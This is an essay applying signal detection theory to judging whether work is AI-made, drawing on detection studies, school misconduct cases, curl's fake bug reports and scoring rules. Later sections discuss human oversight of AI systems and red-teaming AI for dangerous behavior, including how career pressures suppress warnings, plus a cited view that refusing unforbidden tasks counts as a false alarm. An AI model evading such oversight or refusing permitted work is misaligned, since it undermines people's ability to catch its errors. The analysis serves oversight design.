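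AI judges can also be strongly biased toward one answer. In the speech study, several of the nine AI models labeled most dialogues human, while another usually labeled them machine. Since these models had no careers at risk, a strong bias alone doesn't show that a judge fears for their reputation.

### Images, base rates and warnings

Accuracy varies as much within a medium as between media, so an experimenter's choice of items can matter more than the medium. *Is this real?* reports that some studies found people no better than chance at recognizing AI-generated faces, which often looked more real than photographs of actual people. Other studies found 60–65% accuracy. For deepfakes (videos manipulated by AI), accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), people shown a human artwork beside an AI one told them apart 75% of the time, but accuracy for individual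 pairs ranged from 50% to 94%.

People can stay biased toward one answer even after being told the base rate. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) told 210 people that each of 16 videos had a 50% chance of being a deepfake. Participants still tended to mistake deepfakes for real videos more often than the reverse. They could have avoided this by calling half of the videos fake, but they may have trusted their eyes more than the stated base rate.

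One group first read a text about the harm deepfakes can do. Another could earn a £3 bonus if their answer for one randomly chosen video was right. Neither the text nor the bonus improved accuracy. The text might have made missing a deepfake seem worse, but accuracy alone can't show whether it did, because accuracy can stay the same when people become more willing to call videos fake.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that labels on particular videos didn't help people see the flaws in a fake for themselves, and suggests that a label works only if people trust whoever supplied it. The label therefore acts as evidence, like the lie-detection algorithm's verdict. A general warning, such as "some of your teammates may be AI", instead mainly changes the base rate people expect. Participants in the group chats received no such warning, and Yan and colleagues note that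 one might have changed the results.

People may also give the benefit of the doubt without explicitly judging whether an AI wrote something. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) compared readers' impressions of people who had sent them messages. Some readers knew that the sender had written the message, some knew that an AI had, and some were uncertain. If readers gave a sender 7 points for a human-written message and 5 for an AI-written one, an uncertain reader who gave 6.8 would seem to assume only a 10% chance of AI.

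The study offers the reputational hypothesis as another possible explanation. Uncertain readers may prefer to err on the side of trust because making a false accusation seems socially worse than being naive. But a reader who thinks AI messages are rare would also give 6.8 points. Asking readers how likely they think it is that an AI wrote the message would help separate the two explanations.

### Frequent chatbot users

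The best human detectors in these experiments were people who often use AI for writing. Russell and colleagues began with five readers and noticed that the one who edited AI text every day was almost perfect. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. In the first experiment, each reader judged 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, and explained every verdict in a paragraph. Readers were paid $2 per article and got no feedback.

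The five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles and made false alarms on 3.3% of the human ones. The four inexperienced readers performed close to chance, but their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39. The inexperienced readers treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. The experts recognized words that chatbots overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes.

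Across five experiments with different AI models and attempts to evade detection, the experts' majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles. That error was a miss, so the majority never labeled a human-written article as AI-generated.

If a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss and half of the articles were AI-made, the experts would still catch about 84% of AI articles by using their best cut-off, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The inexperienced readers would do best never to call an article AI-made, even though they felt almost as sure of their verdicts as the experts did.

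One expert's results show how a loss of skill can look like caution. The expert began with a hit rate of 86.7% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, which gives a response criterion (c) of 0.19. The final experiment used o1-Pro, a newer model, prompted to avoid the signs the experts had listed. The same expert caught none of the 30 AI articles and made one false alarm. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, c is about 2, which would normally suggest extreme reluctance to say "AI".

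The reader had become barely more lenient towards human authors, since false alarms fell only from two in 30 to one in 30. However, the AI articles now contained contractions and slang, which this reader took as signs of a human. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it can rise when the AI curve moves, even if the judge's standard for human writing stays the same. A school that saw only the falling number of accusations might wrongly conclude that the reader had become afraid to make them.

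Frequent chatbot use doesn't always make people better at telling AI from human. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at finding GPT-5's answers, but not GPT-4's or the human's. In the group chats, knowledge of AI had no clear relationship with sensitivity. The experts in the article study used AI for writing and editing, which may have taught them more about its style than asking it questions would have. The study had only five experts, so we can't tell how many other people who use AI this way would do as well.

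### The missing penalty experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the judge's penalty for a false alarm or a miss in an AI-or-human task. The deepfake study comes close, but its £3 bonus rewarded every correct answer equally. In von Schenk and colleagues' £2 experiment, accusations carried a penalty for the author, but the experiment was about lies and did not vary the penalty.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how the threat of detection affects writers instead of judges. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and about half of them knew that a detection program would scan their work. Other people then compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought was human-written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The statistical test treats all 1,999 choices as independent,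 but they concern only 41 pieces of writing, so a few unusually good pieces could account for the difference. The judges faced no penalty, and because they had to choose between two texts, the experiment would not have revealed any reluctance to call a text AI-written.

An experimenter could fill the gap by having teachers each judge 80 essays, one at a time, after telling them that half are AI-made. Every teacher would earn the same amount for each correct verdict. The experimenter would randomly assign the teachers to four groups that differ only in what their department head learns afterwards.

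| Group | What the head of department sees | Expected shift if teachers fear blame |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Nothing | None (the baseline) |
| False alarms exposed | The teacher's name and every human essay they called "AI" | Towards "human" |
| Misses exposed | The teacher's name and every AI essay they called "human" | Towards "AI" |
| All errors exposed | The teacher's name and both lists | Little or none, if both errors are equally embarrassing |

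The most important comparison is between the second and third groups. If exposure only makes people work harder, both groups should become more accurate without moving their cut-offs in opposite directions. If teachers dislike accusing students regardless of the consequences for themselves, that reluctance should affect all four groups. The fourth group would show whether a false alarm embarrasses teachers more than a miss when both are revealed.

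Teachers should also privately state the probability that each essay is AI-made before giving a verdict, and the head of department should never see these figures. If exposure raises how high a probability a teacher needs before saying "AI" but leaves the stated probabilities unchanged, it has changed the teacher's threshold and not their beliefs. Some teachers in each group should also have a "not sure" option, because fear may lead them to avoid a verdict instead of changing it.

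The essays should be neither too easy nor too hard to classify. If teachers are as close to chance as the people in the group chats, slight differences in their beliefs about the base rate could outweigh the effect of the penalty. If the essays are too easy, there will be few doubtful cases for the penalty to affect. A pilot study could select essays for which the average d′ is about 1.5.

The number of teachers needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. The Adelaide thesis reports a standard deviation of 0.40 in people's c. With that much variation, about ten teachers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5 difference in c between two groups, but detecting a 0.1 difference would take about 250 per group.

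Two more groups could lose money instead of reputation. One would pay three times as much for a false alarm as for a miss, and the other would pay three times as much for a miss as for a false alarm. The researchers could then compare the reputational effect with the monetary one, and might find, for example, that exposure shifts the cut-off as much as a 3:1 penalty ratio does. Even a department head's disapproval is much milder than a lawsuit, so a null result would not show that teachers are unaffected by more serious threats at work.

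## Schools, publishers and red teams: penalties in working institutions

People at work face threats more serious than a department head's disapproval, but no experimenter assigns those threats at random, and no one may ever learn whether an AI or a human made a disputed item. Real cases can show who bears the consequences of each kind of error, but they are much weaker evidence that these penalties cause judges to move their cut-offs.

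### What an accusation costs the student

The Adelphi professor seems to have wanted a mild penalty, since he recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity, according to Marber's ruling. The university ordered the student, who is autistic, to attend a plagiarism workshop, threatened to block his registration if he didn't, and kept the report on file. His parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second alleged offense could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. A teacher who thinks an accusation leads only to a short course may accuse on weak evidence, even when the student could lose far more.

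The harm can also begin before anyone reaches a verdict. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University (ACU) who waited six months for the university to clear her. Meanwhile her transcript showed "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. Integrity officers asked other students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has since dropped.

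UTS's *students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom said they had faced a misconduct investigation. More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, and only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress. But the group is small, and the students were recalling how they had felt. It also includes students accused of ordinary plagiarism, some of whom may have been guilty, so we can't tell how much worse a false accusation of AI use is.

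Students who have never been accused can suffer too. In a YouGov poll, three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed about a detection program wrongly flagging their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). A company that sells student support services paid for the poll.

Fighting an accusation can make it more public. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that a student who challenged her university's finding in court could not use a pseudonym. Some innocent students may prefer to accept a penalty that few people know about.

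### What it costs the teacher

A teacher who makes an accusation has to support it. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told lecturers to submit evidence with suspected cases, but said that suitable evidence might be hard to find. In Chowdhury and Khan (2026), *Evaluation in the Age of AI*, teachers describe spending hours collecting circumstantial evidence and feeling like "Digital Prosecutors". Fifteen of the 20 people surveyed said their institution relied heavily on detection programs, but only four had high confidence in them.

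Every accusation, right or wrong, requires this work, so the work acts like k in the earlier threshold formula and gives teachers a reason to let even a guilty student go. In News Sniffer's *Revealed*, Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading, says that AI use is nearly impossible to prove and that staff also don't want to accuse students falsely.

Mohammadi, Keramati and Rismanchian (2026), in *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI*, analyzed 2,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for professors. Some writers described mutual suspicion between teachers and students. One said that students now saw the teacher only as an obstacle, and another complained that institutions were reluctant to deal with cheating. People who post on such a forum may be unhappier than most teachers, and none of the posts shows how much evidence the writer needs before accusing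 a student.

Teachers can avoid giving a verdict. One professor in the Reddit sample was tired of wondering whether a human had written the essays and switched to handwritten ones. This improves the evidence about who wrote an essay, rather than changing the cut-off for calling it AI-written.

Other teachers punish students without accusing them. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* (2025), researchers interviewed 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area and found that some gave lower marks when they suspected AI use, even on assignments that allowed it. Because the teacher doesn't have to file a report and the student has no charge to contest, she may deduct marks on much weaker evidence than she would need for a formal accusation. A university that counts only formal accusations could conclude that its teachers are cautious when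 some are punishing students on a hunch.

### Which errors come to light

Appeals bring accusations of AI use to public attention, but students who get good grades for AI-written work have no reason to appeal. In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who got a zero after not showing a good understanding of the work in an interview. The student objected that a long time had passed since submission, and the OIA found the complaint justified. In another OIA case, a postgraduate failed a module despite supplying earlier drafts and the correct sources.

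Reddit shows a similar imbalance in attention. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) sorted posts about AI cheating into four groups. The last column of the table below is derived from the other two.

| Subject of the post | Posts | Comments | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student says an accusation was false | 108 | 4,893 | 45 |
| Student cheated and was caught | 33 | 126 | 4 |
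| Student cheated and was not caught | 46 | 285 | 6 |
| Teacher believes a student cheated | 118 | 1,436 | 12 |

A post about a false accusation drew about seven times as many comments as one about undetected cheating. Many comments gave the accused student advice, which a student whose cheating went undetected wouldn't need. Comment counts measure attention, so they don't show which error is more common. Some of the students who claimed to be innocent may also have been lying.

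Submitting AI-written work covertly can reveal misses that would otherwise stay hidden. In a 2024 experiment, researchers submitted ChatGPT's answers to real psychology exams, and 94% went undetected, according to the University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test*. On average, these answers got higher grades than the students' answers. The 6% hit rate could mean that the markers couldn't recognize AI writing, weren't looking for it, or suspected it and said nothing. Without a false-alarm rate for the same markers, we can't calculate d′ or c.

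Universities' records don't show how often accusations are wrong. Internal documents at ACU listed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% for AI use. The university told Bergin that these figures were substantially overstated and that it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. Some students whose referrals were dismissed may have used AI without leaving proof, and some who accepted a penalty may have been innocent.

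The public may not distinguish a flawed procedure from a false accusation. Marber's ruling did not settle who wrote the Adelphi essay, and it faulted the university partly because the same official had issued the original decision and handled the appeal. Yet CBS News reported that the court had found the student did not use AI to cheat. For a professor worried about his reputation, losing on procedure may therefore be as bad as being proved wrong.

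Courts don't always side with students. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* (Ali, October 2026) reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (Cursor, 2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations but was less lenient with two others. The cleared student's case shows that a teacher can be right about AI use and still lose, because the institution must also prove misconduct.

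### Who is wrongly flagged

False alarms fall unevenly on students. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums. They ran about 60,000 posts through a detection program that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. When Chambers and Kelley cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

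If all the posts were human-written, that is four or five extra false alarms per 1,000 posts. In signal detection terms, the curve for likely autistic writers is only about a tenth of a standard deviation closer to the AI curve. The same shift would add more false alarms if the cut-off were lower. A judge who wrongly accused 40% of other writers would wrongly accuse about 44% of these writers, or four extra people in every 100.

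The cause is unclear. Programs like this one often treat predictable wording and even sentence lengths as signs of AI, but the two groups of posts hardly differed on either measure. The program is also old, some authors in the autism forums may not have been autistic, and some recent posts may have been AI-written. Human judges could behave differently. Chambers and Kelley note that the traits one admissions officer treated as signs of AI writing resembled descriptions of autistic people's storytelling. They also cite a survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

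People writing in a second language face a similar risk. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a non-native English speaker who told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether its detection program was less reliable for non-native speakers.

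A judge may also use evidence that is worthless for everyone. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a post in which a student says that a teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written an essay and believed its "yes". The student then had to explain to teachers and school board members how chatbots work. Raising the teacher's threshold wouldn't prevent that kind of mistake if ChatGPT's answer made the teacher certain.

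### Editors, authors and the stigma of using AI

A miss is riskier for editors than for teachers, because readers can check what editors publish. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which existed, NPR reported. A freelancer had used AI to write the list for a company that supplies content to newspapers, and hadn't checked the result. The company stopped working with him, and the Sun-Times promised to hold outside material to its own editorial standards. That August, Press Gazette reported that Wired and Business Insider had removed articles credited to a freelancer who probably didn't exist.

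The Sun-Times responded to a public miss with stricter checking. ACU, by contrast, dropped its AI detection program in March 2025 after concluding that it was ineffective. These changes resemble the cycle Tetlock and Mellers described in intelligence agencies, where the latest public error determines the next correction. But two cases are weak evidence, and both institutions had practical reasons to change. Checking whether a book exists also catches errors by human writers, so an editor can check more often without becoming more willing to accuse anyone of using AI.

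Publicity does less to protect wrongly accused authors when their accusers are anonymous. In 2024 the ecologist Elizabeth Wolkovich described in Nature how a reviewer had called her manuscript the obvious work of ChatGPT. She had written it herself and saved successive versions as she worked. An editor can know that an accusation was false, but an anonymous reviewer risks little public embarrassment for making it.

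Being accused of using AI can hurt someone even if the rules allow it. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants correctly expected others to think less of them for using AI at work. People rated workers who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than workers who got other kinds of help. In a hiring exercise, managers who seldom used AI were less willing to choose candidates who used it, although the penalty shrank when AI clearly suited the job.

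This stigma gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI from editors. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that researchers examined more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on disclosure. The researchers suggest stigma as a reason, but some authors may have forgotten the rule or thought that light editing didn't count. When honest users don't disclose, editors have to guess who used AI, and each guess puts an author's reputation at risk.

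### Real flaws among invented ones

Software maintainers have a related problem, but for them the signal is a real security flaw. A miss means dismissing a report of a real flaw, and a false alarm means spending hours on an invented one. In 2019, the project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, began paying for reports of security flaws. Chatbots later made it easy to write convincing reports about flaws that didn't exist.

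In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI text and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours examining every report.

Suppose three people each spend half an hour on every report. If 5% of reports are real, the team works 30 hours for each real flaw it finds. Stenberg later said the earlier rate was above 15%, which implies less than ten hours. If the team has no other way to sort the reports, examining all of them at the 5% rate is worthwhile only if missing a real flaw is at least 19 times as bad as one pointless investigation. That is easy to accept for software that runs on billions of devices, but the volunteers spend their own time on work that benefits everyone who uses curl.

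Wrongly dismissing a real flaw is also more visible than wasting time on a false report. An outsider who knows the flaw is real can publish it, and an attacker can use it, so the dismissal may become a public disaster, while hardly anyone outside the team sees the wasted hours. Fear for their reputation should therefore make maintainers investigate too much, while exhaustion makes them dismiss reports too quickly.

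Dismissing every report that sounds like a chatbot would mean missing real flaws. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of problems he had found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. AI authorship is at best a clue that a report is false, and a weaker one as AI tools get better at finding real flaws.

Curl changed the payoffs for the people sending reports. Stenberg announced in January 2026 that curl would stop paying rewards, and the project warned that it would ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time. Before this, someone who sent a made-up report might win money and had little to lose. The new penalty discourages careless reports, but it could also deter an inexperienced person who has found a real flaw but isn't sure of it. AI tools were improving over the same period, so better reports afterwards wouldn't show that the new policy had worked.

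### People who oversee AI systems

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal. An overseer who reports few errors may have poor sensitivity, or may notice the errors but have a response bias against reporting them.

Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count errors in judging unfairness. Suppose a hiring program recommends equal shares of male and female applicants but makes more mistakes about the women. An overseer who objects scores a hit if fairness means equal accuracy and a false alarm if it means equal shares. Two overseers could disagree about the program even if they saw the same evidence and feared the same penalties.

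Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build this idea into a broader framework. An overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and willingness to act. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived costs of errors among the influences on interpretation, and reputational cost among the influences on how feasible it is to intervene. In the standard theory, costs affect only the decision to act. If they also change how likely the overseer thinks an error is, the overseer's probabilities will be wrong too, and asking for them won't fully reveal the bias.

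Organizations can create such penalties without meaning to. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting an AI's outputs quickly, which penalizes every objection, even correct ones. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Each person expects to lose less from a miss when the blame is shared.

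The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists and experiments as ways to test whether this oversight works. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but won't find out whether the overseer is afraid to press it. An experiment can measure whether overseers catch errors and correctly override the system, but it takes much more time and expertise.

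Such an experiment also has to include correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests in which people check AI-assisted work. If the test scores only hits, people can do well by objecting to everything, so it should also place true but surprising statements among the errors and count wrong objections. The paper also treats refusing a task that no written rule forbids as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with whoever has the authority to decide. Asking a question usually disrupts the work less than stopping it, so a person can reasonably ask on weaker evidence.

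These works explain how costs could bias an overseer, but they don't measure how far real overseers' cut-offs move.

### Crying wolf in a red team

A red team tries to provoke dangerous behavior from an AI system so that the developer can fix it or hold back the release. The signal is behavior that would cause harm in actual use. A false alarm is a warning about behavior that would have been harmless, and a miss is clearing a system that later causes harm.

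A red team's false alarm can delay a product and take engineers away from other problems. It can also damage the team's credibility, so that managers ignore its next warning. A miss may injure people who had no part in the decision, and it may become public. But it can take months to appear, and everyone who approved the release shares the blame.

Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm. If the developer fixes the problem or cancels the release, the harm never happens, and a skeptic can say that it never would have. A red team can reduce this risk by showing others how to reproduce the behavior. Others can then confirm that the behavior occurs, but they may still disagree about whether it would matter outside the test.

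Clearing a system is harder to justify than reporting a problem, because a test without failures proves little about rare ones. Suppose a system behaves dangerously once in every 1,000 conversations. It has about a 74% chance of getting through a 300-conversation test without a failure. In a million public conversations a day, it would behave dangerously about 1,000 times. The tester can accurately report "no danger found in 300 trials", but calling the system "safe" takes a risk on the public's behalf.

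A red-team tester's own losses from an error may differ greatly from the public's. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for the public, the red team should give a warning whenever the probability of danger is above about 5%. But if a false alarm would hurt the tester's career three times as much as a miss, she is better off keeping quiet unless the probability is above 75%. These ratios are invented, and nobody seems to have published data on how real red teams' thresholds respond to such pressures.

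A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish what penalty people face for speaking up. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

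The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

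The public record doesn't show which account is right, and there is no count of unspoken concerns to show whether employees became more reluctant to raise them. Colleagues who believe the company may take more care with confidential information and warn about dangers as readily as before. Those who believe the researchers may expect trouble for raising even a justified concern. Under the threshold formula, employees who expect that trouble to be worse than what they would personally suffer from a miss will stay silent even when certain of the danger.

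## Setting payoffs so that judges report what they believe

A school that knows how a teacher's losses from false alarms and misses differ from its own can try to remove the difference by changing the penalties she faces. It can also ask her only for the probability that AI produced the work and let someone else decide whether to act on it. Both methods work in theory, but the school rarely knows how much blame she expects or how often she is wrong.

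### Charging for misses

Suppose a school regards a false accusation as three times as bad as a miss, so it wants teachers to say "AI" when the probability is at least 75%. One teacher expects to lose 9 units from a false alarm and 1 unit from a miss, which puts her threshold at 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the school adds a penalty of 2 units for every miss, she loses 3 units per miss, and her threshold falls to 9/(9 + 3), the 75% that the school wants.

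The school can penalize a judge only for the misses it finds. If it finds one in ten, the penalty has to be 20 units for the expected penalty per miss to be 2. That is more than twice what she expects to lose from a false accusation, and she may have made the mistake in good faith.

A bonus of 2 units for every hit would have the same effect on her threshold, because the threshold depends on the difference in value between a hit and a miss. But the school would have to know which accusations were right. If it paid for every accusation its panel upheld, it would also pay for the false ones the panel failed to catch.

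The school could instead cut the teacher's loss from a false alarm from 9 units to 3, perhaps by paying legal costs and keeping her name out of the dispute. Her threshold would then also be 75%, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and the school wouldn't have to find any misses.

All of these corrections require the school to know her private losses, which it will usually have to guess. If she expects to lose only 4 units from a false alarm, an expected charge of 2 per miss lowers her threshold to 57%. If she expects to lose 20, the same charge lowers it only to 87%. The school may also misjudge how often it discovers misses. If it finds two in ten instead of one, the 20-unit charge averages 4 per miss, and her threshold falls to 64%.

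People may also respond less than the formula predicts. In the earlier dot experiment, unequal rewards moved people only about a third of the way to the best cut-off. If half the essays were AI-made, a teacher who responded like that to a 9:1 penalty would say "AI" at a probability of about 68%. That is already below the school's 75%, and a penalty for misses would lower her cut-off even further. The school should measure how its teachers judge before it corrects them.

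The chance that a miss is discovered can depend on the base rate. If twice as many students use chatbots and the school still finds the same number of misses, the share it finds could drop from 10% to 5%. The expected value of the 20-unit penalty is then only 1 unit, and the teacher's threshold rises to 82%.

Harsh charges may also lead teachers to refuse to judge essays, or to keep quiet when they discover a miss of their own. The charges fall mainly on weak judges. With a threshold of 75% and equal base rates, a teacher with a d′ of 1 misses about 73 of every 100 chatbot essays, while a teacher with a d′ of 3 misses 13. Both already use the best cut-off available to them, so the weaker teacher can't avoid the charges by choosing a better one.

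### Asking for a probability

The school can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the teacher how likely it is that an AI wrote the essay and having someone else compare her answer with a threshold. The school can set a low threshold for an informal conversation and a high one for a formal charge, and change either without retraining anyone.

The judge still needs a reason to answer honestly. A proper scoring rule provides one by paying her the most, on average, when the probability she reports is the one she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, or quadratic score, which is a loss equal to (q − y)², where q is the reported probability that the item is AI-made and y is 1 if it is AI-made and 0 if it is human-made. A report of 80% loses 0.04 if the item is AI-made and 0.64 if it is human-made.

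If the judge's true belief is p, her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on how uncertain she is. The second term is zero when she reports q = p and grows as her report moves away from her belief. A judge whose belief is 60% expects to lose 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.33 if she reports 90%.

Squaring the error is essential because a loss equal to the distance between the report and the truth would reward judges for exaggerating. A judge who was 60% confident would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% but only 0.40 by reporting 100%.

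The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what turned out to be true. It is also proper, and Frongillo and Waggoner (2024) give a one-line proof: the score a judge expects to lose by reporting q instead of their true belief p equals a standard measure of the distance between the two probability distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A judge who reports 0% for an essay that proves to be AI-made has an infinite loss, while the worst possible Brier loss is 1, so the Brier score is easier to turn into payments.

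*Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) warns that paying people to report a belief about their own choice can distort the choice. Suppose a teacher labels an essay "human", "AI" or "mixed", and also earns money for accurately stating the probability that her label is right. If she is certain that the essay isn't purely human, she can label it "human", report a 0% chance of being right and get a perfect score for accuracy. The school can avoid this by asking instead for the probability that an AI wrote the essay, which doesn't depend on her label.

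### How fear of blame distorts a probability

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting honestly is a judge's best strategy only if the judge has nothing else at stake. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (2012) calls this the no-stakes condition, and a reputational penalty violates it.

Suppose a judge believes there is a 60% chance that an essay is AI-made. She also expects to lose 0.1, on the same scale as the Brier score, if she rates a human essay at 50% or above and people find out. If she reports 60%, her expected Brier loss is 0.24, and the 40% chance of losing 0.1 brings her total expected loss to 0.28. If she reports 49%, her expected Brier loss rises to about 0.25, but she no longer risks blame, so she does better by understating her belief.

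She would do the same for any belief between 50% and about 67%. A school that later learned who wrote the essays might notice many reports at 49%, more than half of them about AI-made essays, and hardly any in the fifties. If she were blamed only when the school acted on her report, the reports would cluster just below the school's threshold for acting. With a threshold of 75%, a judge who believed 80% could report 74%, which would worsen her expected Brier score by less than 0.004 but avoid an expected loss of 0.02.

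Paying more for accuracy reduces the incentive to misreport. If the school multiplies the Brier payments by ten, only beliefs between 50% and about 56% are worth misreporting. But larger payments also make attitudes to risk matter more, and proper scoring rules assume that people care only about the average payment. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* describes work by Winkler and Murphy showing that, under the quadratic rule, people who dislike risk report probabilities too close to 50%, and people who enjoy it report probabilities that are too extreme. According to *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, this distortion vanishes as the payments approach zero, provided that the expert has no other stakes. A judge who fears blame does have another stake, and when payments are small, that fear remains the main influence on the report.

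Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested in a laboratory what people report when their pay depends on looking well informed. A reporter saw the outer color of a ball, blue or orange, and had to say which color she had seen. The ball's hidden core matched the outer color if the ball came from an informative urn, but was unrelated to it if the ball came from an uninformative one. An evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher. Reporters could lie only when they saw orange, the less common core color.

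When 60% of the cores were blue, a reporter who saw orange should have put the chance of an orange core at 67%, so an honest report was likely to be right. When 80% were blue, the chance was only 43%, so "blue" was the safer report. Reporters did hide orange more often in the second case, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory predicts. But they also hid it often in the first case, where honesty could have served them just as well. In that case, they learned to be honest only when a computer played the evaluator and treated every report as honest.

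In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to judge experts by how accurate their statements prove to be, not by the advice itself. This works for economic forecasts, which can later be checked against what happened. A school that wants to use this approach first has to find essays whose authorship it can establish.

### A sound rule that people don't follow

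Even with no reputation at stake, people may misreport under a rule that makes honesty optimal. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in money. If someone reports a probability of q for an event, their chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. In theory, attitudes to risk shouldn't affect reports under this rule, because anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly.

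The researchers told undergraduates the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. They also told the students that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw how each possible report would change their chances of winning. In that group, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see those figures. When the true probability wasn't 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%.

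Students who saw the figures tended to move their reports towards 50%. Some explained that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked. Moving only part of the way towards 50% also reduced their chance of winning very little. When the true probability was 80%, an honest report gave an 84% chance of winning, and a report of 70% gave 83%.

A misreport that costs the judge one percentage point can matter much more to a school. If the school accuses a student only when the reported probability of AI use reaches 75%, a teacher who believes it is 80% but reports 70% clears a student who would otherwise have been accused.

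A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards 50%, but 39.8% of reports about probabilities other than 50% were still false. Another group began without the figures and learned their chances of winning from feedback after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the wider evidence in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

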